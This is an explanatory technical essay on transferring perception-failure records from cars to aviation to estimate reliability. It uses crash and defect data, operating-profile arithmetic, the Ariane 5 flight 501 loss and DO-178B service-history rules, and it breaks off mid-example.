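# Using perception failures in one safety-critical domain to estimate reliability in another

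## What failure records show and how they become prior estimates

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle or aircraft that turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a description of the surroundings, such as a stopped car 80 metres ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb or a sign beside a taxiway. Millions of cars now have some form of driving automation, and regulators, crash investigators and owners have documented many errors in these descriptions. Far fewer public records exist for aircraft that rely on machine vision, so an engineer estimating how often a landing aid or a delivery drone will miss something has good reason to look at failures on the roads. Roads are then the source domain, where the failures occurred, and aviation is the target domain, which needs the estimate. This approach easily goes wrong, mostly because the engineer has to turn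 a collection of failures into a probability of failure under stated conditions.

### Four kinds of perception failure

A perception failure occurs when a system misses an object, reports one that is not there, misidentifies or mislocates an object, or fails to detect that its sensors are impaired.

A crash in Philadelphia in March 2024 is a clear example of a missed object. A Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free driving mode hit a stationary car at about 72 mph and pushed it into another, and the drivers of both stationary cars died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the last seconds from the Ford's data. The forward camera system detected no threat. A second system, which combines radar and camera signals, detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little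 confidence to request emergency braking.

The opposite error is braking for nothing. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) inquiry into "phantom braking" in Teslas. NHTSA is the US vehicle safety regulator. Owners typically described their cars slowing by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

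Making a system less likely to miss obstacles usually makes it more likely to brake for ones that aren't there. A radar echo from an overpass can look like a stationary obstacle, so according to the NTSB, manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar detects a stopped vehicle. A lower braking threshold might have helped in Philadelphia, but it would also have made cars brake for more bridges. Any miss rate measured on roads therefore depends partly on how many false alarms the carmaker thought drivers would tolerate, and a drone maker may judge differently.

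A perception system can misjudge an object's position, speed or identity. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left that misjudges the position or speed of an oncoming vehicle and starts the turn. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes how a system may mistake a pedestrian for a stationary object and choose the wrong manoeuvre, with potentially catastrophic results.

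Unnoticed impairment begins at the sensor. The catalogue in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a "silent failure", in which a software crash stops the flow of data, and a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which an insect landed on a rear camera and the software built a view of the surroundings with a giant fly in it. The US investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare and fog also concerns impaired sensors.

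Each failure has a failure mechanism, the causal path by which a condition produces the failure, such as glare saturating a camera. Nascimento and colleagues point out that quite different disturbances can produce the same false or missed object, and they chose to simulate only the effects. In their 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without signals, missed detections, phantom objects, blind regions, delays and angle errors all raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position narrowed the gap to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly increase collisions. Simulating effects alone suits a study of consequences, but an estimate for another domain also needs the mechanisms, because a drone may never encounter the condition that caused a car's perception to fail.

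### Types of failure record

A failure record is any documented account of failures in use. The main types differ in who writes them and why:

- Companies file crash reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named firms to report certain crashes if automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.
- Owners send complaints to the regulator or the manufacturer.
- The regulator opens a defect investigation, which pools complaints and company files about one suspected fault.
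- A manufacturer issues a recall, which names a defect and a remedy.
- Independent investigators write accident reports, which reconstruct a crash or two in great detail.

One fault can appear in several kinds of failure record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns Daimler trucks that braked with no apparent obstruction ahead. The agency had 32 complaints and 345 reports from the manufacturer, or 347 in total without duplicates, and 24 of these involved a crash. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in 2023 and upgraded it to a fuller engineering analysis in October 2025.

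Crash reports record only a fraction of perception failures. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), where MTBF stands for mean time between failures, uses a statistical model in which a collision requires both a perception error and a potentially dangerous traffic situation. The collision rate is therefore the error rate multiplied by the probability of being in such a situation. In an extreme case, the Tesla inquiry gathered about 25,900 reports of phantom braking and identified no collisions, so a crash database would contain none of them.

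### Why a count is not a rate

Exposure is the amount of use a record covers, measured in miles, flight hours, flights or encounters. Without it, a count of failures can't be converted into a failure rate. The Tesla inquiry covered 695,000 cars and the Daimler inquiry an estimated 250,000 trucks, with one report for every 27 cars and one for every 720 trucks. Reports per vehicle were about 27 times as high for the Teslas, but this doesn't establish how much more often they braked for phantoms, because neither document gives the distance driven with the system on and publicity affects how many people file reports. Complaints to NHTSA about the Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and the agency noted that complaint traffic coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage.

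Compulsory crash reports cannot be converted into crash rates on their own, because NHTSA does not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on conventional reporting. One crash can generate several reports, which is why NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) called the overall number of reports "not a meaningful safety metric". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked for standardized mileage reporting after using the crash data to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. For a study of driver assistance, MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, was able to pool vehicle-level mileage from several manufacturers, collected through telemetry and dealer visits. Medicine has the same difficulty with side effects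 that doctors and patients report voluntarily, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites regulatory guidance against turning those reporting rates into frequencies.

A failure rate depends on which events are counted as failures, even when the total exposure is known. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes, or 8.5 per million miles. Seven of the 11 were too minor to warrant a report to the motor vehicle authority, and excluding them lowers the rate to 3.1 per million miles.

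Counting distinct faults works no better than counting reports. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives an example from traditional software. A hundred faults that each cause one failure every 5,000 years together add 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that causes one every five years adds 0.2. A system with more faults may therefore be much more reliable.

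### Demands and the operating profile

The most useful unit of exposure for a perception system is often the demand, meaning one occasion on which the system must get something right, such as one approach to a stopped vehicle. A single camera image is too small. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 100 during a five-second approach, all of the same car in much the same light, and if glare hides the car in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Zhao warns that this kind of dependence can make 2,000 observations far less informative than 2,000 independent trials. Salay and colleagues count any image on which the output differs from the truth as a misperception, but they base their safety argument on patterns of misperception, because missing one distant car may do no harm.

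A probability per demand also differs from a rate per mile, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) uses a different statistical model for each. To convert one into the other, an assessor must know how often demands arise. If a detector misses one stopped vehicle in 10,000 and the car encounters one every 500 miles, it averages one miss every 5 million miles. In city traffic with a stopped vehicle every mile, the same detector averages one miss every 10,000 miles.

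Demands differ in difficulty as well as in number. The operating profile is the share of demands that falls under each kind of condition, such as clear air, fog or low sun. Let w_k be the share of demands under condition k, and f_k the probability that the system fails a demand under that condition. The overall probability of failure per demand is then

p = Σ w_k × f_k

that is, each condition's failure probability multiplied by its share, added up over all conditions. Zhao and colleagues obtain the same sum for driving scenarios from the law of total probability. Some invented figures for a detector of stopped vehicles or other obstacles show how much the profile can matter:

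| Condition | Miss probability | Share on the road | Contribution | Share in the target domain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.00001 | 90% | 0.000009 | 60% | 0.000006 |
| Fog | 0.0001 | 8% | 0.000008 | 10% | 0.00001 |
| Low sun | 0.001 | 2% | 0.00002 | 30% | 0.0003 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.000037 | 100% | 0.000316 |

The same detector misses about one object in 27,000 on the road and about one in 3,200 in the target domain, roughly 8.5 times the rate. Low sun accounts for just over half of the misses on the road and 95 per cent of those in the target domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) illustrates this dependence on environment with a railway example, in which a claimed sensitivity of 99.9999 per cent for detecting people on the tracks refers to people in the expected environment.

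Engineers in both fields already use the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system should work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) finds the European aviation regulator's definition similar to the one for cars. It also proposes a formal test of whether two such domains are similar, but the test deliberately ignores how often each output occurs. The road and the target in the table cover the same three conditions, and a match at that level does not reveal the factor of 8.5.

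The example also makes the strong assumption that the miss probability under each condition is the same in both domains. "Low sun" may mean a few seconds of glare at the edge of the picture for a car, but the sun in the middle of the picture for the whole approach for an aircraft landing towards the west. Defining conditions more narrowly helps. The method in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) finds groups of similar conditions automatically and computes a probability of misperception for each. But narrower groups contain fewer demands, so their probabilities are harder to estimate precisely.

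### Priors, posteriors and failure-free use

An assessor who takes a reliability figure from road driving uses it as a prior, the estimate held before seeing evidence from the target domain. The assessor then updates it with that evidence, shifting belief towards the values that make the evidence more likely. The updated estimate is called the posterior.

Suppose the assessor considers only the two totals in the table, 0.000037 and 0.000316, and thinks them equally likely. The system then handles 5,000 demands in the target domain without a miss. The probability of this result is about 83 per cent if the lower value is right and 21 per cent if the higher one is, so the assessor's belief in the lower value rises from 50 to about 80 per cent. The same result would have raised a starting belief of 90 per cent to 97 per cent, and one of 10 per cent to only 31 per cent. With this little target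 data, the result depends heavily on the prior, and therefore on the failure record behind it. Zhao and colleagues accept that prior knowledge can sometimes give sufficient confidence from limited data, provided that the prior properly represents what the assessor knows.

A record with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, even without a prior. If a system fails on each demand independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So n demands without failure give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3/n, an approximation that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples larger than 30. Kalra and Paddock used the exact calculation in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. They found that automated cars would have to drive 275 million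 miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

The limit holds only for the system and the use that produced it. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects to calculations like RAND's because every software update, and every change in the environment, "potentially invalidates previous experience". Zero recorded failures may also mean that nobody checked carefully for them. And a large total can include few demands in the conditions that matter. For example, a detector with 100,000 demands on the road profile above and no misses would have an overall limit of 0.00003. But if only 2,000 of those demands came in low sun, the limit for low sun would be 0.0015, which is 50 times higher, and low sun makes up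 30 per cent of the target profile.

### Three things that might transfer

A failure record from one domain might give another a list of failure mechanisms, an ordering or bound, or a numerical rate. Each requires stronger assumptions than the one before.

Using failure records to list possible failure mechanisms requires little data and few assumptions. For example, reports of phantom braking on sunlit roads with shadows give the designer of a camera-guided drone a reason to test over shadowed ground, even if the mileage is unknown or nobody crashed. The designer only has to assume that the two systems are similar enough for the same causal path to exist in both. The list will be incomplete, because it cannot include mechanisms that road conditions never trigger.

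An ordering ranks conditions or designs from better to worse, and a bound sets a ceiling on a rate. An ordering can hold without exposure data if the things it compares had similar use. In the Daimler investigation, NHTSA found a significantly lower claim rate for trucks with OnGuard emergency braking than for trucks of the same models and years with the Detroit Assurance systems. Those trucks presumably did similar work, so the ordering is believable even though nobody knows either rate per mile. An assessor who applies an ordering to the target domain must also believe that nothing there reverses it. A car may need to see 100 metres through fog and an aircraft a kilometre or more, and at that distance fog could easily be worse than low sun, even if low sun is worse on the road. Similarly, a bound for the road profile holds elsewhere only under assumptions about how the profile changes.

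Transferring a numerical failure rate to another domain requires known exposure, the same definition of failure, the same version of the system, equal failure probabilities under each condition, and a measured profile for the target domain. Zhao and colleagues illustrate a check of such a transfer, with a simulator as the source and the road as the target. In their illustration, the simulator produces 45 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.25 per cent) and the road 17 in 500 (3.4 per cent). They require 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates lie within two percentage points of each other but obtain only 83 per cent, so the simulator fails the check. They add that even estimates that agree may come from very different failures.

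Their check depends on near misses being common. At the rates in the table, 500 target demands would pass without a miss 98 per cent of the time if the road figure were right, and 85 per cent of the time if the true rate were 8.5 times higher. An assessor with only those 500 demands could hardly tell whether the road figure was right or far too low.

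## Ariane 5: a sensor unit with a clean record on Ariane 4

If a road record contains even a little low sun, an assessor can learn something from it about a target domain with more. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket had no such evidence about the sensor unit they reused from Ariane 4, because the condition that made it fail had never occurred on an Ariane 4 flight. The unit had no cameras, but its job was comparable to that of a perception system. It turned raw sensor signals into a description of the rocket's attitude and motion, which another computer used to steer.

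### The loss of flight 501

The first Ariane 5 lifted off from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites. The European Space Agency's first statement, *Flight 501 failure* (1996), reported that guidance was normal until 37 seconds after main engine ignition, when the rocket was at 3,500 metres and travelling at 857 km/h. It broke up two seconds later. Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) put the loss at about $370 million and a year's delay.

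An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions established the cause in about five weeks. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the fault lay in the inertial reference system. This unit contains gyroscopes, which sense rotation, and accelerometers, which sense changes in speed. Its computer uses their signals to calculate the rocket's angles and velocities, then sends the results to the main computer, which swivels the engine nozzles to steer. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one running on standby. The design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

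That software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. It then converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value passed that limit, and the conversion produced an error that the software had no code to handle.

The designers knew that conversions like this could fail, and they protected four of the seven variables they had identified as at risk. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent, and because they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, point out that this reasoning was correct for the Ariane 4 trajectory.

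The conversion belonged to a function that had no use in flight. Before launch, the unit aligns itself by finding the vertical and true north, which it can do only while the rocket stands still. Ariane 4 kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that the crew could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The board presumed that nobody wanted to change code that worked well on Ariane 4. The function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after it failed.

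The standby unit failed first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The specification required a unit with any such error to report it, store the details and shut down its processor, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The gyroscopes and accelerometers worked throughout, but the active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern instead of measurements, and the main computer processed the pattern as flight data. It calculated a large deviation in attitude that had not occurred and swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, the boosters tore loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

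### What the Ariane 4 flights were evidence of

Ariane 4 had flown 58 times by then, and its three failures were unrelated to the inertial units. Even if every flight carried the same type of unit, 58 flights without a unit failure give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 5 per cent on the chance of the unit failing in a flight. This is weak but real evidence that the unit was reliable on flights of that kind.

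Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, use the case to test the practice of accepting a product on its operating history. They assume one hour per flight and credit the unit with all 116 flights that Ariane 4 made up to 2003, which gives 116 hours. The lowest safety level in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, would require 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. They add that the new environment would have invalidated the argument even with enough hours.

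The weighted sum over operating conditions shows why a longer record would not have helped. Take one ascent as a demand, and divide ascents into those in which the horizontal bias stays within the limit and those in which it goes over. The probability of failure per ascent is then

p = w_within × f_within + w_over × f_over

On Ariane 4, w_within was 1 and w_over was 0, because the trajectory in the first 40 seconds could not bring the value up to the limit. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, so w_within was 0 and w_over was 1. The two failure probabilities therefore have nothing in common:

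p(Ariane 4) = f_within

p(Ariane 5) = f_over

The chance of n clean Ariane 4 flights in a row is (1 − f_within)^n. This expression does not include f_over, so the clean record was equally likely whether the unit was certain to fail on Ariane 5 or certain to work. The record is therefore not evidence for either outcome over the other, however large n is.

An assessor can avoid this result only by assuming that the two probabilities tend to be low together, perhaps because careful engineers write code that works everywhere. Suppose the assessor thinks the unit is equally likely to be well made or badly made. A well-made unit never fails on Ariane 4 and has a 10 per cent chance of failing on Ariane 5. A badly made one has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each Ariane 4 flight and a 50 per cent chance of failing on Ariane 5. Before any flights, the estimated chance of failure on Ariane 5 is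 30 per cent. After 58 clean Ariane 4 flights, the assessor is almost sure that the unit is well made, and the estimate falls to just over 10 per cent. More clean Ariane 4 flights can never bring it below 10 per cent, because that figure is the assessor's assumption about how well-made units perform on Ariane 5, which no flight had tested.

A measurement of how close the unit came to its limit on Ariane 4 could have carried over to Ariane 5, although the success rate did not. If the horizontal bias grew roughly in proportion to horizontal velocity (the board says only that the two are related), a value of about 6,600 on Ariane 4 would have implied an overflow at the same point in an Ariane 5 ascent. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

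### Source conditions must cover target conditions

A source record can support an estimate by itself only if it covers every condition that occurs in the target profile. For each of those conditions, it must contain enough demands to estimate the failure probability.

Before checking coverage, an assessor has to know which conditions matter. Nobody on the Ariane project thought that the two rockets flew alike. The supplier had rigorously tested the unit against environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5. The tests did not cover Ariane 5's trajectory, which mattered only because of a function that most people would have assumed was off. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) describes the reused modules as written for a reference environment with well-defined ranges for several trajectory parameters. A coverage check therefore has to include every quantity that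 can affect the software, and a list of failure mechanisms helps to identify those quantities.

The project had two good opportunities to test the unit on the ground against the Ariane 5 trajectory, which its Ariane 4 flights had not covered. Engineers could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 ascent while a turntable reproduced the rotation. Lions concludes that this test would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran it because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The second opportunity was to include the real units in simulations of complete flights, as originally planned. In 1992 the project replaced them with software models, partly because it considered the units fully qualified already. The board accepted the technical reasons for the replacement but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane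 4 as validation. Schäbe and Braband likewise blame the reduced testing on an informal argument from past use.

Experts still disagree about what kind of error this was. The board blamed specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann argues that the software did what its specification required, and that the real fault was failing to establish the range of the horizontal bias for Ariane 5. A hardware circuit with the same limit would have failed too. Jézéquel and Meyer call it a "reuse specification error" and think that writing the limit into the code as a formal condition would probably have prevented the loss. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview of the dispute, finds Le Lann's case compelling and cites a critique by Ken Garlington, who was not persuaded that a programming language would reveal such mistakes more reliably than other measures. The choice between these accounts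 makes little difference to the question of transfer, because on all of them the project never compared the unit's limits with the conditions of its new use.

Coverage can also lapse without a move to a new domain. Schäbe and Braband discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the early treatments would have included few or no such demands. The operating profile changed as operators gained practice, even though the machine and the hospitals stayed the same.

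### Identical backups share a failure mechanism

A standby unit protects well against random faults, such as a broken component. If each unit fails independently once in 1,000 flights, both fail on the same flight once in a million. But if a tenth of those failures come from a mechanism that affects both units at once, a double failure happens about once in 10,000 flights, 100 times as often. On flight 501 the mechanism was entirely shared, because both units ran the same code on the same motion. The standby could not have survived an ascent that disabled the active unit.

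The board traced this weakness to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if the cause is probably a hardware fault and the other unit is probably healthy. On this flight the fault was in the design, so the rule shut down both units even though their hardware was sound. Le Lann adds that more copies would not have saved the flight, and argues that designers must either prove that the design of identical units contains no such faults or use units of different design.

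Ariane 5 had another failure of this type in January 2018, after 82 successful flights in a row. Arianespace (2018), the company that operated the launches, explained that the mission needed its inertial units aligned to an azimuth, or compass direction, of 70 degrees, while most missions to that type of orbit used 90. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) confirms that both units received the usual 90. The rocket flew 20 degrees too far south and left its two satellites in an orbit inclined at 20 degrees instead of 3. This time the hardware and software worked correctly. The shared fault was a wrong input, which comparing the two units would not have revealed because they agreed.

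Two cameras of the same model, running the same detector and facing the same low sun, can similarly fail together. An assessor who multiplies their separate miss rates will get far too low an estimate of how often both miss at once. A record without double failures in the source domain does not justify multiplying the rates in another domain if the conditions that trigger the shared failure were rare or absent in that record.

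### Where the likeness to machine vision ends

The overflow was deterministic and occurred at a known limit. According to Jézéquel and Meyer, a project document stated the 16-bit limit, though in an obscure place. Anyone who compared that limit with the values expected on an Ariane 5 ascent could have predicted the failure without a launch, and simulations after the accident reproduced it from the actual trajectory. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA therefore promised to test the unit across its whole flight domain and to have its alignment function switch off after lift-off.

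Engineers can now automate much of this checking for conventional code. *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* (Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues) describes tools that calculate the range of values each variable can take and can prove that none will overflow. One of them, ASTRÉE, analysed about 8,000 lines of spacecraft control code in two and a half minutes. But the user still has to define the acceptable inputs for each project. Given Ariane 4's range of velocities, such a tool would have correctly proved that the conversion that failed on Ariane 5 could not overflow within that range.

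A learned detector has no explicit numerical limit like 32,767. Training sets its internal weights, often millions of them, but none specifies how thick the fog or how low the sun must be before the detector misses an aircraft. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits. For a detector, that declaration has to rest largely on test results: the conditions tried, the number of demands in each and the number of misses. It is also harder to decide whether the source domain covered the target domain's conditions, because horizontal velocity is a single quantity, while images differ in lighting, distance, background and much else at once. An unfamiliar combination may cause a miss even if each element is familiar.

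A detector's failure record may be more informative than Ariane 4's in one respect, because a detector's performance often declines gradually and misses can become more frequent before they become certain. If a detector misses one vehicle in 10,000 in thin haze and one in 500 in thicker haze, the record gives some warning about fog, even if it includes no data from fog. The conversion on Ariane worked for every value up to 32,767 and failed at 32,768, so a count of its failures could give no warning.

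## Aviation's rules for crediting software with service elsewhere

The Ariane 5 project relied on an informal argument from past flights when it reused Ariane 4's sensor unit. Civil aviation already had written rules for such arguments in DO-178B, a standard for airborne software published in December 1992 by RTCA, a US standards body. The rules let a manufacturer offer a product's service history, the record of its earlier operation, in place of some of the evidence normally required. The service history can come from another industry, so a record from cars could in principle qualify, though in practice very few software records of any kind do.

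### What DO-178B requires

DO-178B is mostly about how a manufacturer develops software. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 66 requirements on planning, development, verification, quality assurance, configuration management and dealings with the regulator, and lower levels must meet fewer. An applicant can use service history as an "alternative method" of meeting one or more of these requirements if the regulator agrees.

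Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, analysed these rules for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The standard defines a service history as a "contiguous period of time" during which the software runs in a known environment and its successive failures go on record. The word "contiguous" stops an applicant from leaving out stretches in which the software misbehaved or lay idle. Six things then decide whether the history is acceptable:

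- Configuration control: whether the manufacturer knows which version was running.
- Problem reporting: whether failures in service reliably reached the record.
- Stability and maturity: whether the software has settled down or still needs frequent fixes.
- Relevance of the environment: whether the old use resembles the new one.
- Actual error rates: how often the software went wrong during the period.
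- Effect of modifications: whether changes along the way have made the earlier part of the record obsolete.

The standard sets no minimum number of hours and no formula for the error rate. The applicant proposes both in a plan and negotiates them with the regulator.

The test of error rates is awkward because DO-178B rejects them elsewhere. Its committee examined methods for estimating the probability of errors remaining after verification and concluded that none gave sufficiently trustworthy results. Ferrell and Ferrell describe the effect as a "virtual moratorium" on using software reliability to gain approval. US rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean a probability of one in a billion or less per flight hour. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take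 a century for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. The standard therefore relies on a qualitative judgement of whether a service history is long and relevant enough.

DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept service history as an alternative method. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular, also gives usage history a role when a manufacturer reuses software that the agency approved under an older version of the standard. The manufacturer has to look for safety-related difficulties in service, mandatory repair orders and unresolved problem reports, and plan how to deal with any it finds. The software earned its original approval by means other than usage history, and that approval can stand if the history is acceptable, the software level is high enough and the software needs no changes.

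### The handbook's four groups of questions

Ferrell and Ferrell reviewed almost 200 references and interviewed practitioners in other industries for their handbook. Its worksheets contain 88 questions in four groups. The handbook has no official force, since the FAA lists such studies under *Research Reports*, separately from policy and guidance.

More than half of the questions concern problem reporting. Users who find a way around a fault often stop reporting it, and a supplier may log only its first occurrence. Some users install a patch and others don't, so the service history is split between versions, and only history from versions similar to the one on offer counts. Suppliers may also fix a minor fault that annoys many customers before a dangerous one that affects a few. One question is whether anyone has checked if faults that were harmless in the old domain would be dangerous in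 the new one.

The questions about operation compare the software's modes, procedures, user training and behaviour in abnormal conditions between the old use and the new one. Normally the functions the new use needs should be a subset of those the old use exercised. If 10,000 copies are in service but only 10 are used in a similar way, only those 10 contribute to the history. An applicant should also be cautious if the software had a less critical job before. Ferrell and Ferrell use Ariane 5 as their example here, and think that studying its operations could have revealed the fault as easily as studying its environment.

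In the handbook, "environment" mainly refers to the computer, including its processor, memory, precision, timing and recovery from errors, but the handbook's example also involves how a system is used. The designers of the Patriot air defence system expected it to engage aircraft and to run for hours at a time. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia it was used against missiles and ran for days without a restart, and an uncorrected drift in its clock built up until it failed to intercept a Scud. Ferrell and Ferrell think this problem, unlike Ariane's, would have been hard to spot in advance. An assessor comparing the two uses would have had to recognise that time since switch-on mattered.

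The last group concerns time, and in the handbook Ferrell and Ferrell are sceptical of hours as a measure. A service history is useful because it shows the software repeatedly performing its functions correctly, and hours matter only because a longer period makes it more likely that every function has been used. If software runs only during landing, for five minutes of a two-hour flight, then 10,000 flight hours include about 417 hours of relevant use, or 5,000 landings. Ferrell and Ferrell suggest counting events such as landings where that suits the software better, which amounts to counting demands. They also point out that DO-178B doesn't specify when a change is big enough to restart the service period. To discourage applicants from adjusting the target to fit the data, the worksheets include a question about whether they chose an acceptable error rate before analysing the history.

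A history that passes all of this still replaces only part of the normal evidence. It provides evidence in two of the six areas that DO-178B covers. The problem reports bear on configuration management, and the service itself bears on verification, because running software is a way of testing it. Verification accounts for about 60 per cent of the requirements, so the credit could be large. But a service history does not directly show how the developers planned or designed the software. International committees tried to draw up tables of the requirements that a history could satisfy, but never won general acceptance for them. One committee also failed to agree on minimum periods of service for each level, because the proposals came from software reliability theory, which some members thought immature.

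### The 2016 report and its minimum periods

Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, took up the same questions for the FAA. They worked at Thales Avionics, a manufacturer of aircraft electronics, and turned the existing guidance into decision diagrams. An applicant compares the old and new environments in this order:

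1. Identity. Is it the same product, down to the part number? If not, the applicant has to show that the differences don't matter. Replacing a resistor or tidying the code may be harmless.
2. Connections. Does the product use the same inputs and outputs? Even a switch to a duplicate input may activate different code.
3. Internal settings. Are the same functions switched on, with the same thresholds and filters?
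4. Data. Do the inputs arrive in similar volumes, at similar rates and within the same range of values?
5. Physical conditions. Are heat, cold, lightning and power interruptions any worse than before? If so, the product may need more testing.

The comparison of data is the most relevant to perception. In one of the report's examples, a program checks for a message every 20 milliseconds and declares a fault if none arrives for 100 milliseconds. In its old use, the sender transmitted every 40 milliseconds, which left plenty of margin. In the new use, the sender transmits every 100 milliseconds, so the slightest delay could trigger a fault that never occurred in earlier service. The range of values in the old use must also contain the range in the new use, and the applicant must cover any gap with further evidence, such as tests. Nobody made this comparison for Ariane 5's horizontal bias. Mutuel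 and colleagues know of no numerical threshold for deciding when two environments are similar enough.

They also propose a simpler route that treats the product as a closed box and requires a minimum period of service. The periods below are in equivalent flight hours, next to the safety objectives in European rules for large aeroplanes. A safety objective is the highest probability of a failure that a safety assessment allows.

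| Software level | Worst effect of failure | Safety objective, per flight hour | Minimum service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000,000 hours |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 hours |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 100 hours |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 hour |
| E | None | None | None |

The periods come from a short formula:

minimum hours = C / P

P is the safety objective, and C is the reused part's contribution to the failure in question. If every failure of the part led to a catastrophe, C would be 1 and level A would require a billion hours. The periods in the table correspond to a C of one in a thousand at every level. An applicant would have to justify that value for the aircraft concerned, which Mutuel and colleagues admit may be difficult.

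The periods are also short for what they are meant to show. The method accepts up to one failure in the minimum period. A part that fails once per million hours on average, which is the level A limit, would have one failure or none in a million hours about 74 per cent of the time. A part that fails twice as often would still pass about 41 per cent of the time. At level D, a single hour of service is barely evidence. The calculation also assumes, because statistics are lacking, that design faults occur as often as random ones. ED-153, a European standard for ground-based air traffic software, is stricter at its highest level, where it accepts no service history. It requires a year without failure (8,760 hours) at the second-highest level and six months at the next.

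The closed-box method was a proposal that would have required changes to the guidance. Applicants were using the detailed comparison, and most of its decision paths lead to discarding the service history. Mutuel and colleagues write that projects considered service experience only for hardware at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, and never for software. Mutuel and colleagues therefore had no real software history to include in their report.

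Hardware can get credit for service elsewhere more easily than software can. Its standard, DO-254, explicitly allows experience from outside aviation, and a memorandum from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set thresholds for commercial components. At level A, a component needed two years of use and more than a million hours in aircraft or other safety-related applications, including cars. Alternatively, it could have 100,000 such hours plus 10 million in other uses, such as banking or telecommunications. An hour in a car thus counted as much as an hour in an aircraft. This is reasonable for a processor, which executes the same instructions in both, but it would be much less reasonable for a program whose performance depends on the scene outside the vehicle.

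### A car's obstacle detector offered for an aircraft

Suppose a supplier has a camera-based detector that finds stopped vehicles ahead of a car, and offers it to a cargo aircraft manufacturer to detect vehicles on the runway during landing. The detector runs in 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, for a total of 36.5 million hours a year. Even if a new version comes out every month, each one accumulates about 3 million hours, three times the minimum that Mutuel and colleagues propose for level A.

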